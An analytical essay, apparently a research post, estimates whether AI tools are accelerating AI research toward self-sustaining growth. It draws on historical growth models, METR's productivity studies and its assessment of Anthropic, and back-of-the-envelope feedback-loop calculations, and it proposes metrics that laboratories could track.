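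Some evidence supports the population account. The economist Michael Kremer compared five regions that were long isolated from one another and found that their ranking by technology in 1500 exactly matched their ranking by population in 10,000 BCE. The chance of a perfect match by luck is 1 in 120. But Davidson notes that Eurasia may have started with better plants and animals to domesticate, which could explain part of the ranking. He also cites Ben Garfinkel, who doubts that new ideas were the main source of growth before the Industrial Revolution.

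The timing fits less well. David Roodman fitted a model of this kind to world output since 10,000 BCE, and growth around the Industrial Revolution was faster than the model predicted. Most research on very long-run growth explains the period by a one-time change in how the economy worked. The oldest figures are too uncertain to show whether growth accelerated smoothly or jumped suddenly. Extending the smooth curve is also risky, because it predicts infinite output in 2047.

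### Hanson's growth modes

In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, Robin Hanson describes history as long periods of steady growth separated by short, sudden transitions. The number of human hunters and gatherers doubled about every quarter of a million years. Farming communities doubled about every 900 years, about 250 times as fast. The industrial economy doubles about every 15 years, 60 times as fast as farming communities did. Each transition took less time than one doubling in the period before it.

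In Hanson's account, k in the toolmaker's equation stays close to 1 within each period, while g jumps once between periods, as it did when the toolmaker reorganized her shop. On this reading, growth has sped up enormously twice without a sustained takeoff.

Hanson suggests that another transition of similar size could make the world economy double every week to every month. His own ratios give longer doubling times, from about three weeks (15 years divided by 250) to three months (15 years divided by 60). A more serious problem is that he has only two transitions to work from, and his measure changes along the way from the number of people to the value of what they produce. He also mentions two possible earlier transitions, but calls them very speculative.

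### How much of the acceleration came from tools

Under the population account, tools mattered because they fed people. A plough could contribute by keeping more people alive, some of whom would have useful ideas, even if it helped nobody think. The steam engine and the spinning machine certainly raised output, but for growth to accelerate, that output also had to lead to more people.

The period since 1880 is the closest available test of what tools do without that link. Researchers gained far better tools, yet growth did not accelerate. The test is imperfect because growth might have slowed without those tools, which would fit Jones and Tonetti's estimate for automation since 1950. In that case, tools could account for much of growth even though they did little to accelerate it.

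Hanson reaches a similar view from a different argument. He argues that improving one part of a large system brings ever smaller gains to the whole, and that no single technology had a visible effect on world output between 1950 and 2003. He writes that machines have taken over human tasks for centuries without setting off explosive growth, and that they usually made the remaining human tasks more valuable. For example, the wages of machinists and car designers rose when factories began to mass-produce cars.

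Hanson expects this to change if machines come close to human ability across a wide range of tasks, because a small improvement would then let them take over many jobs at once. People could also build machine workers much faster than they can raise and educate children. Hanson thought the most likely route was to copy human brains into computers, which nobody has done, but the economic argument would apply to any machine that can do most mental work as well as a person.

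### The dispute over precedents

Newman cites chip design as one of several precedents against an AI explosion. Teachers train the next generation of teachers, and evolution changes the mutation rates it depends on, yet neither process has run away. He adds that every such loop in the Earth's history must have reached some limit, because the Earth still exists in its current form, although AI could be the first exception. The Earth's survival is weak evidence for this, because nobody would be left to draw the opposite conclusion if a runaway process had destroyed the planet.

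Newman's other examples stopped short of runaway growth for different reasons, and those reasons matter more than the number of examples. He says that human intelligence limits teaching, while manufacturing limits chips. An AI that could outthink people would remove the limit on teaching, so teaching is a poor precedent for such an AI. The manufacturing limit would remain until machines could also build and run the factories.

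The AI researcher François Chollet argues more broadly that civilization is already a system that improves its own intelligence, and that its problem-solving ability has grown only linearly. Crivello, in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, replies that population and income per person have grown exponentially or faster, but these are different measures from problem-solving ability. Felten's chess example showed that the same progress can look linear on one scale and exponential on another, and neither Chollet nor Crivello explains which scale determines how fast the next improvement arrives.

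Crivello also objects that everything is unprecedented until it happens. That is true, but it could be used to defend any prediction. His better argument is that AI can multiply in a way that people can't, because once one system can do a researcher's job, its owner can run a million copies. Davidson makes the same comparison more carefully, arguing that if AI could replace people in both production and research, more output would buy more AI systems, and the feedback loop that broke around 1880 could resume.

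The precedents therefore favour different conclusions for tools that leave essential work to people and for machines that need no people. Chip design is the strongest evidence about the tools. It has a direct feedback loop, decades of data and strong outside investment, yet it didn't accelerate. The evidence is stronger because the extra people and money should have made acceleration easier. We can learn little from this history about machines that need no people, because no such machine has existed. The closest precedent is the growth of the human population, in which the economy produced its own researchers, and that loop did accelerate.

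AI tools that do most of a job fall between the two kinds of precedent. Davidson considers both explosive growth and stagnation plausible this century, and he does not think 120 years of steady growth rule out another acceleration. The chip industry's experience suggests that it would be useful to measure how much checking and deciding people still have to do when they use a tool, and whether that amount shrinks as the tool improves.

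## What AI tools have done to AI research so far

AI tools can speed up a single task without speeding up AI progress much. A programmer may write code sooner, but her team still has to turn it into finished software, her laboratory has to use the software in research, and the research has to produce better models. Researchers have taken some measurements at each of these steps, and most of the gains shrink at later steps.

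### Faster tasks

One influential experiment found that AI slowed programmers down. In 2025 METR had 16 experienced open-source programmers work through 246 tasks in projects they knew well, and randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. They took 19% longer on the tasks where AI was allowed. They had expected AI to reduce their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%.

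The 19% figure is out of date because the programmers used tools from early 2025. But they overestimated their speed with AI by a factor of about 1.5 (1.19 divided by 0.80), and that error still matters because many newer figures come from asking people how much AI helps them.

By spring 2026 people were reporting much larger gains. METR (2026) surveyed technical workers, asking one question about how much faster they worked with the AI tools of around March 2026 and three about how much more value they produced. Cunningham and colleagues summarize the answers as gains of 1.4 to 2 times. METR calls surveys a useful complement to other evidence but a flawed one, mainly because people find it hard to answer complicated quantitative questions accurately. If these workers were as overoptimistic as the programmers in the trial, AI changed their output by between a 7% loss and a 33% gain, though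 there is no particular reason to expect the same error from different people with better tools.

AI tools can also speed up tasks that have little value. Someone may get a chart from an AI model ten times as fast as she could draw it by hand, but if she would never have drawn it by hand, it may add little to her work.

Counting what people produce avoids relying on their impressions. He and colleagues reported in July 2026 that pull requests, the changes programmers submit for others to review, had risen to 2.09 times their baseline. In September, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI had raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match. If both figures apply to the same programmers, each successive 1% increase in coding went with about a quarter of a percent more releases. Testing, reviewing and deciding what to release may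 explain the difference, as checking did in chip design.

### From code to research

AI companies report even larger increases in code. Cunningham and colleagues cite Anthropic's claim that the amount of code merged per engineer per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, modeled what this implies for a researcher's total output. Assuming each line of code is as good and as concise as before, all his models give a gain of more than twofold from coding agents alone. He presents this as his own opinion, and others at METR disagree.

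If researchers used to spend half their time coding, producing eight times as much code raises their total output 2.8-fold (the square root of 8) in the Cobb-Douglas case. The gain is 2.7-fold if the elasticity of substitution σ is 0.5, and 2.9-fold if σ is 2. Substitution matters little here because the calculation starts from the amount of code produced rather than the speed of the tool. The share of time spent coding matters much more. If it was a quarter, the gain is only 1.7-fold. If AI takes twice as many lines to do the same job, the eightfold increase in code is really fourfold, and the 2.8-fold gain falls to twofold.

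Staff give higher estimates when a company asks them directly. In the system card, or technical document, that Anthropic published with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, staff reported that AI made them about four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think this is very likely an overestimate. By October, users of Anthropic's most capable internal model put the figure at around 12 times, according to *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express. That was twice what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5.

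These later figures come from interviews and informal polls on Slack, the company's chat system. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and because a faster employee does not make the whole company faster by the same factor.

Even if the 12-fold figure is accurate, the company's gain could be much smaller. Ho and Whitfill gave computing power two thirds of the weight in AI research and people one third. In the Cobb-Douglas case, making people 12 times as fast raises research effort only 2.3-fold, and making them four times as fast raises it 1.6-fold.

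Some evidence suggests that AI now helps with more than writing code. Anthropic compared its models' decisions with those of human researchers at points where a project could go in different directions. Cunningham and colleagues report that Mythos Preview made the better choice 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for Claude models released in 2025. Recent models also generally beat people who are given 8 to 40 hours on optimization problems, but the models solve few complex debugging problems. As in chip design, finding the cause of a failure seems to be one of the harder tasks to hand over to AI.

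### How much of the work AI leads

Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August while people supervised, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, which is an obvious weakness.

The writer Ramez Naam notes in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that, in the same data, Claude collaborated on or led more than 90% of the work but completed none of it autonomously. By the definitions used here, this is augmentation on a very large scale.

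We can't work out from the 26% alone how much faster the research goes. Suppose a project used to take 100 hours. Claude now leads 26 of them, and supervising it takes a tenth of the time the work would have taken. If Claude saves no time on anything else, the project takes 76.6 hours and goes 1.3 times as fast. If Claude also halves the time for another 64 hours of collaborative work, the project takes 44.6 hours and goes 2.2 times as fast. In this second case, most of the time saved comes from work that Claude doesn't lead.

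OpenAI published figures on how often its models finish internal research tasks without help. Naam reports that the models succeeded 86% of the time on tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. They succeeded 80% of the time on tasks that would take roughly 15 minutes, and July's results were similar to the average for the first seven months of 2026.

Errors add up over a longer project. If a model succeeds at each short task 86% of the time, and its failures are independent, it completes ten in a row only 22% of the time. The real rate may be higher, because models can notice and correct some of their mistakes. But if a researcher has to step in several times a day, the model can't be left to run a project for weeks.

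OpenAI is nevertheless using AI far more than before. In July it said that the share of its research computing power used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. The increase suggests that OpenAI expects a return, but it doesn't show how large the return has been.

### Whether AI progress has sped up

If AI makes research much more productive, models should start to improve faster. In May 2026, Todd wrote in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that it was too early to tell whether this was happening. Anthropic had released three much stronger models in quick succession, which could have been the start of an acceleration. But the jump to Mythos could also have come from using more computing power for training.

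Anthropic gradually came closer to reporting that AI had doubled the pace of its research. In a public document in August, the company said that AI had sped up its research considerably, though less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version of the document gave a central estimate just below two. The company thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. In September Anthropic still reported no sustained doubling of progress due to AI.

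The most detailed outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR's staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though it had free use of Anthropic's models for the work.

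METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into a single score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but said it would not be surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

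METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training computing power as the cause of the acceleration. It guessed that AI caused most of the acceleration, perhaps about 80%. Staff told METR that AI was still mainly helping people rather than doing research autonomously. If METR's guess is right, tools that assist people have raised the growth rate of AI capabilities at a leading company. Engelbart's team and the chip designers left no comparable evidence of an acceleration.

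The size of the effect is much less certain. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it analysed the data. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. Anthropic may have understated its earlier progress, which would make the recent rise look steeper, or its models may be less closely tuned to the tests than other companies' are.

The comparison period may also have been unusually slow. The journalists Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that the acceleration might apply only to tasks that a computer can grade, not to messy work that is hard to define. That would fit the narrow acceleration that Cunningham and colleagues considered more likely in the near term.

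Outsiders can't check most of this because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. In a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish argued that the details are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up research but said it was hard to tell exactly how much, and he promised a report with the company's own analysis. His concern about helping other developers is reasonable, but the redactions leave readers relying on METR's judgement, and METR says its own researchers and Anthropic's are very unsure how to interpret the redacted evidence.

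The findings surprised many people who follow the subject. thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, recalls that Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Anthropic estimated 1.5 or more in September and later 1.7, before METR estimated 1.9. Much of the change between these estimates came from adding data on newer, unreleased models, so they don't show that the rate itself rose within weeks. Looking only at released models, one can still argue that Mythos was a single jump and that the pace has otherwise stayed the same.

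### What a doubling implies about the loop

A doubled growth rate can be a sign of takeoff, but a feedback loop too weak for takeoff can also double the growth rate. METR's estimate can be used to calculate a rough value of e × r, which must exceed 1 for growth to accelerate by itself, though METR did not make this calculation.

Suppose extra people and chips alone would make AI improve at a steady rate. Each 1% of improvement makes research more productive, which leads to a further improvement of e × r percent, and that improvement leads to another. If e × r is 0.5, each 1% brings another 0.5%, then 0.25%, and so on, for a total of 2%. In general, if e × r is below 1, the growth rate settles at 1 / (1 − e × r) times the rate without AI's help.

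| Estimate of the speed-up | Value | Implied e × r |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest result across METR's analysis choices | 1.1 | 0.09 |
| Low value that would not surprise METR | 1.3 | 0.23 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 | 0.29 |
| Anthropic's models | 1.9 | 0.47 |
| High value that would not surprise METR | 3 | 0.67 |

If only 80% of the acceleration comes from AI, the speed-up due to AI is about 1.7 rather than 1.9, and e × r is 0.42. Every value of e × r is well below 1. At these values, growth is faster than before, but it stays fast only while more people and chips are added from outside. Without those additions, progress would be slower than exponential.

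The calculation's weak point is its assumption that the growth rate has already settled. A loop with an e × r above 1 would also pass through a doubling before speeding up further. The two cases are hard to tell apart with a year of data, just as the toolmaker's three workshops were after five years. The calculation also assumes that AI contributed almost nothing before October 2025. If it already contributed a little, the same acceleration implies a somewhat higher e × r now.

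METR saw no evidence of bottlenecks that would stop further progress over the next 12 months, but it has little confidence in that conclusion and changed its view of the bottlenecks several times during the assessment. If AI takes over more research tasks, e will rise, and so will the speed-up. If e × r reached 0.75, progress would settle at four times its original pace, which would still not be runaway growth.

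### How much each better model adds

Before METR's assessment appeared, Cunningham and colleagues estimated the strength of the loop in a different way. They asked how much more research a laboratory gets done when its models gain one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which is the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8.

They multiply three quantities:

- the return to research r, which they take to be 1
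- the percentage rise in research effort for each extra point on the index, for which they have almost no direct evidence
- the response of the index to better algorithms, which they put at 6.5.

The 6.5 comes from comparing models' scores with the computing power used to train them. It means that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points (6.5 times the natural logarithm of 2). With r at 1, doubling cumulative research effort doubles efficiency. For the loop to sustain itself, the resulting 4.5 points must double research effort again, which requires each point to raise effort by about 15% (1/6.5, compounded continuously). The condition would hold if Opus 4.8 made Anthropic's research 15% more productive than Opus 4.7 did.

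To compare this with reality, Cunningham and colleagues started from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 with its coding tool, Claude Code. Studies at that time had found no conclusive gain from AI. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and the Mythos Preview system card had included staff reports of a fourfold gain. A fourfold gain is two doublings, so research effort doubled about every 8 points, or rose by about 9% per point. Even with the fourfold figure, which is probably too high, this is below the 15% threshold.

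The result changes a great deal with the assumptions.

| Gain in research effort | Over how many points | Rise per point | e × r, with r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourfold | 16 | 9% | 0.56 |
| Fourfold | 8 | 17% | 1.1 |
| Twofold | 16 | 4% | 0.28 |
| Fourfold for people, who are a third of research effort | 16 | 3% | 0.19 |

The second row matters because the 9% is an average. If early coding agents added almost nothing and the whole fourfold gain came in the last 8 points, the latest models would already be above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain per point to be rising, and note that moving from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than moving from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did.

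The reports of a 12-fold gain at Anthropic suggest the same. Staff had reported half that gain with Mythos 5, so the rise would be above the threshold if the newer model scored less than 4.5 points higher. But this treats staff's reports of their own speed as a measure of the company's whole research effort, and the last row of the table shows that doing so can make a threefold difference.

The return to research, r, matters just as much. If r is 0.4, as the slowest estimate of algorithmic progress implies, the threshold is 38% per point. If r is 2.1, as the fastest implies, the threshold is 7%, and the 9% in the original calculation would be enough for takeoff. The figure of 6.5 could also be too high if new algorithms work well only on larger computers, because better algorithms would then add fewer points on a fixed stock of chips.

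So the calibration can't settle the question, and Cunningham and colleagues call it a back-of-the-envelope calculation. Still, their central value for e × r of 0.56 is close to the 0.47 implied by METR's assessment. The two values come from largely different data, one from staff reports of their productivity and the other from how fast models improve. But both rely heavily on evidence about Anthropic, so they may share errors that come from studying one company.

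### Naam's case and the replies

Naam is more sceptical. He argues that the loop would have to be five to ten times as strong to sustain itself, let alone run away. He expects AI to keep improving faster than nearly any other technology and thinks it will far surpass people in fields such as formal mathematics, where a computer can check every answer. But he doubts that this will lead to an explosion in every field without a major conceptual breakthrough.

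Much of Naam's case depends on the difference between benchmarks and real research. METR estimated that Mythos Preview could complete 80% of coding tasks that take people three hours. Epoch's rule of thumb is that this length doubles with every five points on its index. Naam uses the rule to predict about 4 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol and 11 hours for GPT-6 Astra, two newer models from OpenAI. These predictions are 16 and 44 times the 15 minutes from OpenAI's own research tasks.

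Naam acknowledges that this compares different kinds of tasks. OpenAI's staff may also give better models harder problems, which would hide improvement by holding down the success rate for a given length of task. The gap is still good evidence that a model with an 11-hour score on benchmarks can't work unsupervised on research for 11 hours. It is weaker evidence of how much the model helps a researcher who checks on it every 15 minutes.

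If Naam's "five to ten times" refers to e × r, he puts it between 0.1 and 0.2, which means AI would raise the pace of progress by only 11% to 25%. Counting how much people have sped up and allowing for the rest of research can easily produce similar figures. The assumptions in the last row of the calibration table give 0.19, and replacing the fourfold gain with a twofold one would give 0.09. But Naam's range fits only the lowest of METR's estimates for Anthropic. When he wrote in September, he could reasonably say there was no clear sign of faster progress. METR's report weakened that part of his argument.

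Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* summarizes work by Luis Garicano and Alex Imas. They accept that AI progress has accelerated but show that each unit of progress has cost more in research spending than the last. They conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. Their conclusion is consistent with METR's finding, because a laboratory can move faster while spending more on each successive step, but it makes a high value of r less likely.

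The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel disagrees with the sceptics. He points out that AI went from failing to add four-digit numbers reliably to solving one of the most famous open problems in mathematics in about three years. He thinks AI research resembles mathematics, because many of its answers are easy to check and a persistent researcher can find many easy gains. He argues that today's systems already work about ten times as fast as people, and that an automated researcher would also work nights and weekends, so it could do roughly 50 times as much work in a week as a person.

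His argument is about AI that matches the best human researchers, which would mean full automation. A person still has to direct the work, so it doesn't go 50 times as fast. The comparison with mathematics is also only partly right, because a computer can check a proof in minutes, while checking whether a new training method works on a large model can take weeks of computing. The comparison is better evidence that AI will soon do some research tasks extremely well than that it will soon do all of them.

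METR's report persuaded several forecasters, including the AI Futures Project, to expect major milestones sooner. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi thinks there is a substantial chance, though below 50%, that AI will be able to do all AI research in 2027. He also warns that small changes in the acceleration people assume when extrapolating exponential growth can lead to very different dates. The estimates of e × r show how large those changes could be. Growth settles at twice its original rate when e × r is 0.5 and at ten times when it is 0.9, but it never settles if e × r is 1 or more.

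### What laboratories could measure

Better measurements could narrow these ranges. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes metrics that AI companies, governments and outside researchers could track to learn how far AI has automated research, whether safety work is keeping pace with capabilities work, and whether people can still oversee the process. Several would also help to estimate the strength of the feedback loop.

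| Metric | What it could show about the loop |
|---|---|
| How researchers divide their time | Which work tools have taken over, and how much checking and deciding remains |
| Randomized comparisons of people with and without AI | How much a tool really speeds up research |
| Staff surveys | Changes in reported gains, at low cost |
| Number of researchers | How much of the progress comes from added people |
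| Division of computing power between uses | How much goes to experiments, to training and to AI researchers |
| Share of research spending that goes to equipment rather than staff | Whether AI and chips are replacing human work |

Data on how researchers spend their time would be especially informative, because under Amdahl's law it gives the tool elasticity e directly. If researchers now spend most of their day checking what AI has done, a faster AI model will help little unless it also makes fewer mistakes. Chan and colleagues suggest collecting this data with time-tracking software, and using surveys as a cheaper way to follow reported productivity.

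Cunningham and colleagues would add a trial that randomly assigns researchers better or worse models. The usual comparison, between using AI and using none, measures the total gain so far, but the calibration requires the gain from one more point on the index. A laboratory could estimate that by giving half its teams a new model a month before the others and comparing the two groups. It would have to compare their research results, because counting code would repeat the problem with the eightfold figure.

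Companies could collect most of these data, but they have commercial reasons to keep them secret. Chan and colleagues recommend that governments build systems for confidential reporting, possibly publishing only industry totals. This would partly address McCandlish's concern about giving rivals a roadmap. Industry totals could show how spending and computing power are changing, but they would hide differences between companies. METR's estimates of 1.9 for Anthropic and 1.4 for all developers suggest that those differences may be large.
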